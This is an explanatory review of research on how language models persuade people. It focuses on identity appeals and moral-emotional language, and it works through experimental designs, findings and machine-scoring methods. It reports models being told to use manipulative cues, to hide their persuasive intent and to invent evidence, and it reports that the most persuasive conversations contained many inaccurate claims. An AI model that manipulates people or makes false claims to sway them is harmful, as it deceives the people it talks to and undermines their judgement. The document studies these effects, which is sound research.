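# Measuring how well language models persuade through identity and moral emotion

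## Persuading by argument and persuading by identity

Persuasion means changing what people believe or do by appealing to their judgement, in a way they could in principle resist. Jones and Bergen (2024) use roughly this definition in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of persuasion by large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They exclude coercion and divide persuasion into rational persuasion, which uses open reasons and evidence, and manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide.

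A model can hold millions of conversations for very little money, so researchers want to know how far those conversations shift opinion on elections, health or spending. Most of their tests measure persuasion through arguments and facts. Sermons and campaign speeches also appeal to the listener's membership of a group. An *identity appeal* is a message that gives membership of a religion, nation, party or other group as a reason to agree or act. It often comes with *moral-emotional language*, words such as "shameful" or "disgrace" that express a moral judgement and an emotion together. It is hard to measure what either one adds to an argument, because speakers rarely use them alone.

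### Measuring a change of mind

A typical experiment asks people how far they agree with a statement, such as "I would give blood this month", on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers randomly assign people to a group that receives a message or a control group that receives no message or an unrelated one. If the control group then averages 52 and the message group 58, the *attitude change* is 6 percentage points. Other influences, such as the day's news, also shift answers, but they affect both groups alike, so the subtraction removes them. Because the figure is an average, six points could mean that everyone moved a little, or that one person in ten moved by sixty and the rest did not move.

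The meaning of a measured persuasion effect depends on what the control group saw. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies for Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The control group read cards with one-sided arguments while the other participants talked to a model, so the results show how much more the conversation changed beliefs than the cards did. They are reported as odds of strengthening or reversing a belief, which do not translate directly into points. Similarly, measuring what a religious appeal adds requires a comparison group that reads the same facts without the appeal.

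### One request in four versions

Suppose a hospital in a Canadian town is short of blood and writes several notices that differ only in their last sentence. Each one begins, "The hospital has two days' supply of type O blood left. Giving takes about an hour, and the centre is open until eight tonight."

| Version | Last sentence |
|---|---|
| Facts alone | If you are free at some point today, please come and give. |
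| Religious appeal | Loving your neighbour is part of being a Christian, so please come and give. |
| National appeal | Looking after one another is part of being Canadian, so please come and give. |
| Moral-emotional language | Letting a patient go without for want of an hour would be shameful, so please come and give. |

All four versions make the same factual claims about the stock, the time and the opening hours. If the religious version persuades more people than the plain one, those claims cannot be the reason. The sentences are also about the same length, so adding the appeal does not give the reader much more text.

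Keeping the content fixed takes care, because a change in wording can add information. The "shameful" version implies that a patient may go without blood, which the plain version does not. "As Christians, we look after our neighbours" would tell the reader that the sender is a Christian. Such information about the sender's own group, or *source identity*, may persuade by itself. The version in the table does not reveal the sender's faith.

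The last sentence alone doesn't make any of the four manipulative. A Christian reader can see the reason offered and reject it. Persuading with facts isn't always fair either. Jones and Bergen point out that there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion, since a speaker can mislead by choosing which facts to mention.

### Why belonging might persuade

Four theories from psychology bear on whether that last sentence should matter, and for whom.

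The oldest of them is social identity theory. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, defined social identity as the part of a person's self-image that comes from the social categories they feel they belong to. They built the theory on experiments in which researchers sorted people into two groups at random, told them the sorting was based on a trivial test, and asked them to award money to others whom they knew only by code number and group. Participants favoured their own group. They even gave it less money when doing so widened its lead over the other group. Billig and Tajfel then told participants that the sorting was random, and the favouritism persisted.

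Dividing money differs greatly from changing an opinion, so these experiments support identity appeals only indirectly. However, a condition that Tajfel and Turner attach to the theory also applies to persuasion. People must see the membership as part of who they are; being classed as members by others is not enough. A lapsed Christian whom the census counts as a Christian should barely respond to the religious version of the notice. Careful researchers therefore measure *identification strength*, how much the membership matters to a person, before they show the message. They also look separately at the *matched audience*, the people who belong to the group.

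John Turner and colleagues went on to develop self-categorisation theory, which deals directly with influence. People sometimes think of themselves as individuals and sometimes as members of a group. When they think of themselves as group members, they treat fellow members as a good guide to what is true and right. Which group they identify with at a given moment depends on the subject. Spears (2021), in *Social Influence and Group Identity*, describes an experiment in which Lea and colleagues formed discussion groups of four, each with a man and a woman from Britain and a man and a woman from the Netherlands. Opinions on whether British food is bad diverged by nationality, with each side moving towards its own group's view, while opinions on whether television should show more sport diverged by sex.

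On this theory, the national version should work best on readers who already think of giving blood as something Canadians do. It could also fail or backfire, as Spears suggests Christian norms may do with secular groups, by having little effect or provoking them to push back. Spears also cites a study of recycling by White and colleagues, in which the norms of a group predicted the behaviour of people who identified strongly with it, but general norms about what one ought to do did not. Strong identification can also work against a persuader. *Oneness and Climate Reasoning Bias* (2026) starts from the prediction that the more people have invested in a political identity, the harder they will resist a message that criticises part of it.

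Moral foundations theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others, holds that moral judgement draws on several intuitive concerns, usually listed as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *Do Binding Moral Foundations Predict a Hypothetical Moral Behavior?* traces loyalty to the human need to belong to groups, and links it to patriotism and group pride. The national version of the notice appeals to loyalty, and the "shameful" version mostly to care. Each should be more persuasive to people who give that concern more weight. *Moral reframing* applies this idea by arguing for a position in terms of the moral values the audience already holds. Audiences do seem to differ in the weight they give these concerns. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* reports that people from South, East and South-East Asian cultures gave more weight to loyalty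 and purity than Western participants did.

Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, found that the standard model of five moral foundations poorly fits questionnaire answers from 11,496 people. Their proposed model separates loyalty to clan from loyalty to country. If they are right, someone with a high loyalty score may be devoted to family but indifferent to country, so a single loyalty score would poorly predict who will respond to a national appeal.

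The last of the four, the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986, concerns how carefully people think about a message. Those who think carefully respond to the quality of its arguments, while those who lack the time or interest respond to simple cues, such as whether the speaker is an expert. *Elaboration and Validation Processes* (Briñol and Petty, 2015) describes an early experiment in which students read a proposal for a new exam. When the exam was due to start the next year, strong arguments persuaded students more than weak ones, and the speaker's expertise made no difference. When it was ten years away, students were swayed by the speaker's expertise and not by the quality of the arguments.

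An identity appeal can affect this process at more than one point. A reader who barely glances at the notice may take "Canadian" as a cue that it is for people like them and probably fine. A reader who is already thinking hard may view the arguments more favorably because of the appeal. For readers in between, the appeal can make the message feel relevant and prompt a closer look, which helps strong arguments and hurts weak ones. A patriotic line added to a weak case could therefore lower agreement. Briñol and Petty stress that all this can happen when a communicator changes the frame "with no change in actual content".

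They add that when readers notice only at the end that a message matches them, the match can make them more confident in whatever they were already thinking, good or bad, so the position of the appeal may change its effect. They also say that opinions people reach through careful thought last longer than opinions based on a cue. Researchers who measure opinions only once, a few minutes after the message, cannot tell the two kinds apart.

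Spears argues that group membership can work as a kind of evidence rather than competing with reasons. Someone unsure whether donating is safe, for example, may sensibly give weight to what people in their own group think. The two views are less opposed than they seem, since early studies in Spears's review found that speakers from the listener's own group were more persuasive and that listeners also considered their messages more thoroughly. Pairing the same identity appeal with strong and with weak arguments would help to separate these effects. If the appeal makes both arguments more persuasive by the same amount, readers are probably using it as a cue, whereas a wider gap between the two would mean it has made readers examine the arguments more closely.

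### Production, effect and spread

Discussions of persuasive AI often conflate three quantities. *Propensity* is how often a model uses a given kind of appeal. *Efficacy* is how much the appeal changes what people believe or do. *Spread* is how widely people pass the message on.

Propensity is the easiest to measure because measuring it requires only text. *Persuasion Index* (2026), a scheme for scoring persuasive features of writing, lists national-identity words such as "nation", "country" and "people". Searching for those three words would miss the national version of the blood notice and flag a harmless sentence about people who need blood.

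*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) reports a fuller audit, based on 6,000 simulated conversations with five models that started from questions posted on Reddit. When the models had no instruction to persuade, 7,654 of their 7,657 turns still contained at least one persuasive technique. Since nearly every turn contained one, the mix of techniques is more informative. Logical appeals appeared in 68.9% of model turns and in 22.6% of human replies to the same posts. The human replies used more negative emotion and more social pressure, occasionally including threats. A program played the user in every conversation, so these results show which techniques the models used, not whether they changed people's minds.

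Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity and efficacy together and found that higher propensity brought no detectable gain in efficacy. They told one version of the model to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt and hostile talk about other groups. They gave another version only a hidden goal. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the first version's responses contained such cues, against 8.8% of the second's. Both versions moved people more than the cards did on most of the outcomes, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions. This does not show that the cues have no effect, because the comparison combines eight of them and some may have cancelled out others.

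How widely a message spreads is also different from how well it persuades. People share messages for many reasons, including to show friends which side they are on, and a viral post may circulate mostly among people who already agreed with it. Regular donors could share the "shameful" notice ten thousand times without the blood centre gaining a single new donor. Spears makes a related criticism of research on social networks, which can trace how influence travels without explaining why anyone accepts the message.

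### Does identity need its own test?

The first reason to think so is that religious revivals, nationalist movements and trade unions have all recruited people by offering them a group to belong to as well as by making arguments. David and Turner found a small experimental parallel, which Spears reviews. Radical feminists influenced moderate feminists when the researchers presented both as part of one movement, but not when they presented the radicals as a separate group. A test that varies only the arguments would not detect this effect.

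The usual test settings may also favour persuasion by argument. Researchers often draw on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. These people expect reasoned debate, so they are not typical of a crowd at a rally. Online experiments can encourage the same expectation, though less strongly. Akbulut and colleagues, for instance, asked participants to learn more about a topic, which invites them to weigh information. Findings from one country may also not hold in another. Akbulut and colleagues note that most earlier experiments of this kind used American and British samples, and in their own study participants in India differed significantly from those in the US and UK in 22 of 24 comparisons.

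However, facts may account for most of a model's persuasive effect. In earlier large experiments, as Akbulut and colleagues summarise them, the factual richness of a model's messages mattered more than tailoring them to the individual. Models also favour logical appeals by default. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay about AI influence on governments, lists fit with a person's identity as one of eight things that shape belief, and treats the AI's record of being useful and right as a primary advantage. Each extra version of a message also needs its own group of participants. If identity appeals turn out to move opinion by only a fraction of a point, the money for those participants would be better spent on checking whether the models' factual claims are true.

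This is a serious objection, but the evidence behind it doesn't rule out an effect of identity appeals. Fact-heavy messages can persuade more than other styles and still become more persuasive when an identity appeal is added. A small average effect can also hide large effects in opposite directions. Suppose a third of the town's readers are committed Christians, and the religious notice raises their willingness to give blood by six points but irritates everyone else and lowers theirs by three. The average change is zero, and a researcher who didn't ask about religion would conclude that the appeal has no effect.

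## What the largest persuasion experiments with models found

The view that models persuade mainly through facts rests largely on one set of experiments. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 British political issues and compared eight instructions for how to persuade. Telling the model to supply facts worked best, while telling it to argue from the listener's moral values worked worse than giving it no strategy.

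The researchers, from several universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, judging by their accounts on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Their abstract gives the number of responses as the number of participants, but some people took part more than once. The repeats do little harm to the comparisons between strategies, because the researchers randomised each time.

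### From the first rating to the second

Participants first answered a short writing question, which screened out incoherent replies, and gave their age, education, party and political views. The software then picked an issue at random, such as whether the UK should reach net zero emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they supported the policy, thought it was a bad idea and expected it to have good consequences, and they explained their view in writing.

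The researchers then assigned participants to groups at random. In the first experiment, three-quarters talked to a model that tried to persuade them, and one in twenty read a single 200-word message. The rest were the control group, most of whom chatted with a model about something harmless, such as dogs or iPhones. The researchers also randomly chose which model did the persuading and which strategy it used, and they told the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. Participants could stop after two turns or continue for up to ten, and the conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Participants then rated the same three statements again.

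The researchers adjusted the measured attitude change for each person's initial attitude. The control group heard nothing about the issue, unlike the one in the studies by Akbulut and colleagues, so the measured change includes the effect any competent case for the policy would have had. Reading a single message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and talking with it moved them by 2.9 points more. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

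### Eight strategies

Most of the eight prompts were a paragraph long, but the basic one told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. The table shows each strategy's attitude change relative to that basic prompt, averaged across the experiments. The last column shows the average number of fact-checkable claims per conversation in the third experiment, which used four of the strongest models of early 2025.

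| Strategy | Instruction to the model | Difference from the basic prompt, in points | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Lead with new facts, studies and expert opinion | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Mixed | Choose freely among the other strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Combine many kinds of argument and rebut objections | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Establish a shared community and show that its members agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
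| Basic | Be as persuasive as you can | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Tell vivid stories about other people | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Find out the person's moral values and argue in those terms | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Ask and listen first, argue later | −1.53 | 2.4 |

The basic prompt moved opinion by 8.34 points relative to the control group, and the information prompt moved it by 10.60, which is 27% more. Moral reframing and deep canvassing persuaded people less than the basic prompt did, by margins unlikely to be due to chance. Subtracting those shortfalls from 8.34 shows that they still changed attitudes by about 7.6 and 6.8 points, respectively.

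Moral reframing trailed the basic prompt by a quarter to three-quarters of a point in the earlier rounds and by 1.8 points in the third experiment. For deep canvassing, the shortfall grew to 3.5 points. Deep canvassing was at a disadvantage in this setting because the model had to ask open questions, repeat back what it heard and hold back its evidence until it understood the person's view, in a chat that the person could leave after two turns.

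### Does each extra fact persuade?

To explain the ranking, Hackenburg and colleagues measured *information density*, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. They used GPT-4o to extract these claims, 466,769 in all. Two professional fact-checkers also counted the claims in 198 messages, and the average of their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87.

They then estimated the correlation across strategies between the average number of claims and the average final attitude. It was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.99. In the July 2025 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues had reported nearly the same result, 0.76 with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99.

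Strategies with more claims probably tended to persuade more, but the interval is too wide to show how closely the two were linked. If the true correlation were 0.09, the number of claims would account for less than 1% of the variation between strategies, and at 0.99 it would account for nearly all of it. The correlation uses only eight data points, one for each strategy, even though each strategy was tested in thousands of conversations. The pattern does not depend on the information prompt alone, since the averages for the other seven strategies in the third experiment still correlate at about 0.77.

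The researchers also estimated that each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more attitude change, with a much narrower interval of 0.23 to 0.38. This may not be the effect of adding a claim, because the researchers randomised the instructions and not the number of claims. The information prompt also told the model to use analogies, correct misconceptions and cite experts, and any of these could have contributed to the change.

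Some of the detailed results don't fit a constant effect per claim. Under the information prompt, Grok-3 made about 35 claims per conversation and moved opinion by 11.8 points, while an August 2024 version of GPT-4o made about 11 claims and moved it by 10.4. At 0.30 points each, the 24 extra claims should have added about seven points, but the difference was less than one and a half. Perhaps each additional claim adds less, or Grok-3's claims were worse, as more than half of them were inaccurate.

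A second measure gives the researchers firmer support. After the conversation, participants rated how much they agreed that they had learned a lot. Across strategies, this rating correlated with persuasion at 0.90, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.00. The rating doesn't rely on automated judgments of what counts as a claim, but it does rely on participants' impressions, and people who have just changed their minds may be more willing to say that they learned something.

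Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that information density explains 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all the conditions in the three experiments, which also varied the model and its training. The figure is 75% among models that companies such as OpenAI had trained themselves. Information density was the best single predictor the researchers found, but other factors account for a large part of the variation.

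### Training for persuasion and tailoring to the person

The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive through training. One method used a *reward model*, a second AI system that scores possible replies. They trained it on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment to predict a person's final attitude from the dialogue so far. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

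Choosing among candidate replies added 2.32 points with freely downloadable Llama models. It made the small 8-billion-parameter Llama model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The average gain was only 0.63 points with models that companies had already trained heavily. The researchers suggest that these models write candidates that are too similar for the choice to matter. Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no significant effect.

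The researchers did not specify which style the reward model should prefer, so it could select for facts, flattery or group loyalty, whichever seemed likely to work. For the Llama models, its choices raised the number of claims by 1.15 per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that would explain about a third of a point of the 2.32-point gain. Participants' sense of having learned something rose too, by 3.3 points, which would explain about 1.3 points of the gain using the matching estimate for that measure. Even on the larger figure, about a point came from something else in the replies, which the researchers do not identify. Identity appeals are one of many possible explanations. The reward model could choose only among replies that the persuading model had written under its assigned strategy, so it could not add an appeal that none of them contained.

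Personalisation is closer to an identity appeal, because it lets the model fit its argument to the listener. In the first experiment, the researchers gave some models the participant's initial rating and written reasons. Later they added details such as age, gender, education, ideology, party and trust in AI, and used them in training and in scoring replies. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of about 8.5 points without it. No personalisation method added a full point on average in any experiment.

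Tailoring messages helps only if different people respond to different messages, and Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that such differences are small. Their test covers party better than religion or nation, because they recorded which party participants supported and how strongly but did not ask about faith or attachment to country. The experiment also did not restrict how the models used participants' details. A model told that someone votes Labour may pick an argument about public services without appealing to them as a Labour supporter.

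### The cost in accuracy

Many of the facts were wrong. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim from 0 to 100 for accuracy, and the researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. These ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of the two fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of claims passed. The information prompt lowered that share, most of all in the newer models:

| Model, third experiment | Accurate claims under other prompts | Accurate claims under the information prompt |
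|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 90% | 84% |
| GPT-4.5 | 82% | 72% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 78% | 62% |
| Grok-3 | 73% | 45% |

The reward model had a similar but smaller effect, lowering the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points in the Llama models. The researchers also looked at the 500 conversations they predicted would be most persuasive, based on the model, training, prompt and personalisation. On average, these conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points and contained 22.5 claims. Of those claims, 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16% in a typical conversation.

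Hackenburg and colleagues lean towards the view that falsehoods in such conversations are a by-product of producing so many claims, rather than what makes the conversations persuasive. When they told one large Llama model to invent evidence whenever that would persuade better than the truth, it persuaded no better than it did with the ordinary information prompt. This is a weak test, because the instruction lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points. A comparison across conditions in the third experiment gives stronger evidence. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.31 points more persuasion, but the gain disappeared almost completely if the claim was inaccurate.

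A test of identity appeals has to allow for this. If one model writes plain, fact-filled messages and another writes patriotic ones with fewer facts, the plain messages may persuade more people partly because they include statements that a careful reader would have rejected. The four blood notices avoid this problem because they all contain the same facts.

### Elections, single messages and newer models

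Other large experiments had similar results. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and in the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the US, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, and a model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters by about 1.5. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points. Lin and colleagues found that these effects were larger than those traditional political advertisements usually have, and that models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

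The models in these conversations relied mostly on facts and evidence about the candidates. When the researchers barred a model from using facts, it persuaded considerably less. Facts were persuasive even though voting is closely tied to party loyalty, which makes elections a harder test for them than most policy questions. Removing the facts shows how much they contribute, but not how much an appeal to loyalty would add if the facts stayed in.

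*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 people that used single written messages instead of conversations. Messages from older models shifted views on policies such as a carbon tax and an assault weapons ban about as much as messages by ordinary people did. Readers who found the AI messages persuasive tended to see their author as factual, logical and dispassionate, while those who found the human messages persuasive tended to see their author as original. These impressions don't establish what changed readers' views, but they suggest that models and people may persuade by somewhat different means.

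*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on tailoring and interaction. All four kinds of AI message tested changed attitudes, but neither tailoring the message to the person nor turning it into a conversation did much better than one generic message. This agrees with the British results on tailoring but not on conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues put more trust in their own much larger samples. A study with a few hundred people per group can easily miss a three-point difference, and would almost certainly miss the half-point effect of personalisation.

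Newer models persuade at least as well as older ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. The AI followed the information strategy. In the first experiment, it beat randomly chosen members of the public by 8.2 points and elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had picked the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. In the fourth, it raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

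The researchers then looked for the source of this advantage. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write each reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over debaters who had since practised against it fell from 4.1 points to zero. Practice had led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, but their one-point gain was too small to rule out chance.

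This fits the idea that models are more persuasive because they supply more information, but a shorter message also has less room for rebuttals, sympathy and appeals to the reader's loyalties. The AI in the 2026 experiments followed the information strategy, so those experiments don't show whether moral reframing or a norms prompt would still be less persuasive than that strategy on newer models.

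### How far this counts against identity appeals

Hackenburg and colleagues found that, on average across hundreds of issues and many models, the strategy built on evidence persuaded people more than the strategies built on psychology. They argue that this counts against politically motivated reasoning as the main explanation. Theories of such reasoning hold that people resist facts that threaten their group, so a persuader does better to work with their identities and values. The other changes that reliably made models more persuasive, such as the reward model, also raised the number of claims the models made. The results agree with earlier research on people persuading people. The researchers cite an experiment by Tappin, Berinsky and Rand in which partisans remained just as open to a persuasive message when their own party's leader took the opposite side.

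The norms strategy strengthens an already strong case against expecting identity appeals to outdo facts. It came closest to an identity appeal, since the model had to establish a shared community, describe how others in it saw the issue and cite figures the community respected. Its average advantage over the basic prompt was 0.04 points, with an uncertainty range of roughly −0.4 to +0.5. In the third experiment, the norms conversations contained almost eight more claims than the basic ones but persuaded slightly less. At 0.30 points per claim, they should have been more than two points ahead. Either claims about what other people think are weak evidence, or something about the approach put participants off.

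One likely reason is that the models did not know which religion, town or nation their listeners cared about. A person making the same appeal would usually know the audience and often belong to the group. The researchers did not ask for a religious appeal in any of the eight prompts. Appeals to the nation appear only as "national greatness", one of thirteen devices the model could use under the debate prompt, and again in the mixed prompt, which repeats it. The debate prompt did well, but the researchers do not report how often models used that device.

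The averages also combine all participants. The researchers asked about party but not about faith or national attachment, so anyone analyzing the data could identify the matched audience only for party.

The norms strategy did no better when the researchers tested more varied issues, so the choice of issues matters less than it might seem. For the first ten issues, the researchers looked for moderate public support, which left room for opinions to move either way. Most are practical trade-offs about matters such as drug prices, rail and tax, on which few people argue as Christians or as patriots. The 697 issues that followed were much more varied and included immigration and religious freedom.

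It is harder to know how well the models carried out their instructions. The researchers had GPT-4o rate how strongly each strategy was present in 1,000 conversations, and the assigned strategy scored highest in every group. So the models did attempt moral reframing, but the ratings are little evidence of how well they did it, and no human checked them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their results concern these strategies as the models used them, and that people may see an AI as lacking empathy. Experiments in which people wrote the morally reframed arguments are separate evidence.

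The results are hard to apply to the blood notices mainly because the strategies left less room for facts. Under moral reframing, models made fewer claims than under the basic prompt in every experiment. At 0.30 points per claim, the missing facts would explain between a third and three-quarters of the shortfall, depending on the experiment. The rest could come from the moral language, the time spent asking about values or clumsy writing. Only a comparison that holds the facts fixed, as the notices do, could separate these explanations.

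## Scoring messages by machine

Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate whether their models had attempted moral reframing, and no person checked the ratings. Much research on persuasive text now relies on programs to score messages, because a program can score a hundred thousand in the time a person needs for fifty. The program may count words from a list, apply a written definition as a human coder would, or simulate an audience. Counting and coding can establish propensity, but only a simulated audience can estimate efficacy without human participants, and so far simulated audiences have matched real people poorly.

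### Counting words

The simplest tool is a list of words sorted by moral theme. The best-known list, the Moral Foundations Dictionary, has virtue and vice words for each moral foundation. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) describes the dictionary's second version, in which the virtue words for loyalty include "allegiance" and the vice words include "treason" and "enemy". A program counts the listed words in a text and usually divides the count by the text's length.

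A later, extended dictionary of about 3,270 English words uses weights instead of fixed categories. To set the weights, researchers had 557 people highlight moral passages in real texts, then calculated how strongly each word was associated with each foundation. "Kill", for instance, has a weight of 0.40 for care.

Moral-emotional lists include only words that express both a judgement and a feeling. The method comes from *Emotion Shapes the Diffusion of Moralized Content in Social Networks*, a study of how tweets spread. If such a list contains "shameful", the moral-emotional version of the blood notice scores 2.4%, because one of its 42 words is on the list. The national version would probably score zero. It would probably also score zero for loyalty, because a general list of loyalty words is unlikely to include "Canadian".

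Word counts also go wrong in the other direction, by finding appeals that aren't there:

| Sentence | Listed word | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| There is nothing shameful about fearing needles. | shameful | Negation: the writer rejects the judgement |
| He called non-donors a disgrace, and I told him to stop. | disgrace | Quotation: the judgement is someone else's |
| What a patriot, too busy to spare an hour. | patriot | Irony: the praise is a reproach |
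| Giving blood is safe. | safe | Plain meaning: the sentence is a factual claim |

The last row describes a real risk, since the Psychonomic Society's *The Extended Moral Foundations Dictionary* gives "safe" and "fight" as examples of moral-emotional words, next to "hate", "greed" and "shame". Quotation is a particular problem with chatbots, because a reply that summarises both sides of a dispute will repeat each side's moral vocabulary without making either side's appeal. A program can reverse the score of a word that follows "not", but this does not correct for irony.

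The extended dictionary exists only in English, so other languages need new word lists. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used a translation program to convert the dictionary's word stems, back-translation to check them, and native speakers to review the doubtful ones. Despite this care, the weights still come from people reading English texts, and a word that sounds like a grave accusation in one language may be a mild scolding in another.

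These faults affect results. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) cites evidence that dictionaries have poor precision compared with trained language models, meaning many passages the dictionaries flag are not about the moral value in question. *MFTCXplain* (2025) describes research in which the link between people's moral concerns and their use of dictionary words was inconsistent across moral foundations. Wang and Inbar note that whether moral language in political texts was associated with left-wing or right-wing views depended on which dictionary researchers used.

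### Moral words in model arguments

*Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farré, 2024) is an early machine-scored comparison of arguments written by language models and by people. The texts came from an Anthropic experiment in which people rated their agreement with one of 56 claims, such as that shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat, before and after reading an argument of about 250 words. Claude 3 Opus persuaded people about as well as human writers did. Its arguments were harder to read and contained more moral words, for both virtues and vices, but their emotional content did not differ significantly from that of the human arguments.

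The finding about emotion is weaker than it seems. The emotional score is the sum of the positive and negative values that a word list called AFINN gives to the words in an argument, so an argument full of outrage and hope can score near zero, just like one with no feeling in it. The significance tests may also make chance differences look more reliable than they are, because the analysis probably counts each argument three times, once for each reader. Claude wrote 224 arguments, covering 56 claims under four different prompts, but the analysis has 672 entries for Claude.

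Kao, Panasyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Building Resilient Information Ecosystems*, counted moral words on a much larger scale. They had three models attack 972 press releases from ten US defence, intelligence and research agencies. Each model attacked every release with each of 23 propaganda techniques, once as a press statement and once as a social media post, which gave 134,136 texts. The table shows how the moral words in these texts divided among the foundations. Its last two columns are for flag waving, an appeal to patriotism or group pride.

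| Model | Care | Loyalty | Authority | Fairness | Purity | Flag waving: care | Flag waving: loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

GPT-4 and Gemma 2 used care words most, while Llama 3.1 used loyalty words slightly more than any other kind. Because the five shares add up to about 1, they show only which kinds of moral words a model used most, so a text with two moral words could have the same profile as a text with fifty.

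Flag-waving is the only technique on the list that plainly appeals to the nation, so its columns are the most useful for anyone interested in identity. In all three models, the technique scored higher on care than on loyalty. The scoring rules seem a likelier explanation than the one Kao and colleagues give, which is that patriotic appeals work by arousing shared concern. Text about defence contains many words for protection, which count as care. The researchers also counted only virtue words, so an attack that accused an agency of treason against the nation would have added nothing to the loyalty score.

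### A codebook and two coders

A language model can use the sentence around a word, so it can distinguish "shameful" from "nothing shameful". To use a model as a coder, researchers write a codebook of definitions with examples and prompt the model to apply it to each text.

*A Generalizable Rhetorical Strategy Annotation Model Using LLM-based Debate Simulation and Labelling* (Ji, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) sorts arguments into causal, empirical, emotional and moral types. Its codebook defines a moral argument as one that relies on ideas such as right and wrong, justice, virtue or duty. It also counts feelings such as compassion and betrayal as moral, so most moral-emotional language would fall under the moral type and other emotional language under the emotional type. Five copies of GPT-4o, each prompted to play a different American, rated every argument from 1 to 5. Correlations between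 their average ratings and those of trained human annotators ranged from 0.60 for emotional arguments to 0.72 for moral ones. This is decent agreement, but the arguments were fairly easy to rate because other copies of GPT-4o had written them with instructions to use or avoid a particular strategy.

None of those four headings would pick out an identity appeal, and even a heading called "identity" might not. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2025) used trained classifiers to score three older models' replies for nine social dimensions, including identity, a shared sense of belonging to a group. Their example of identity, a sentence about other people being members of their tribe, mentions a group without giving anyone a reason to agree or act. A codebook for identity appeals has to distinguish mentioning a group from using membership as a reason, with examples of each.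 "Looking after one another is part of being Canadian, so please give" counts as an identity appeal, but "Canadian hospitals are short of blood" doesn't.

Before trusting a model with the codebook, researchers need to know whether people can apply it consistently. Two people code the same texts without seeing each other's answers. Suppose they look for identity appeals in 100 messages:

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no |
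|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: yes** | 30 | 10 |
| **Coder A: no** | 10 | 50 |

They agree on 80 of the 100, but some of that agreement could be luck. Each coder says yes to 40 texts. If both handed out their answers at random at that rate, they would both say yes to 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the texts and both say no to 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, and so agree on 52%. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the coders filled:

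κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.28 / 0.48 ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. By a common convention, 0.58 is moderate.

The correction matters most when the appeal is rare. Suppose both coders say yes to 2 of the 100 texts, both say no to 90, and they disagree on the other 8, with each coder saying yes to 4 of those. They agree on 92% of the texts. But each says yes to 6 texts in total, so chance alone would produce about 89% agreement, and kappa is only 0.29. Identity appeals are probably rare in ordinary chatbot replies, so high percentage agreement on its own is weak evidence that coders can identify them reliably.

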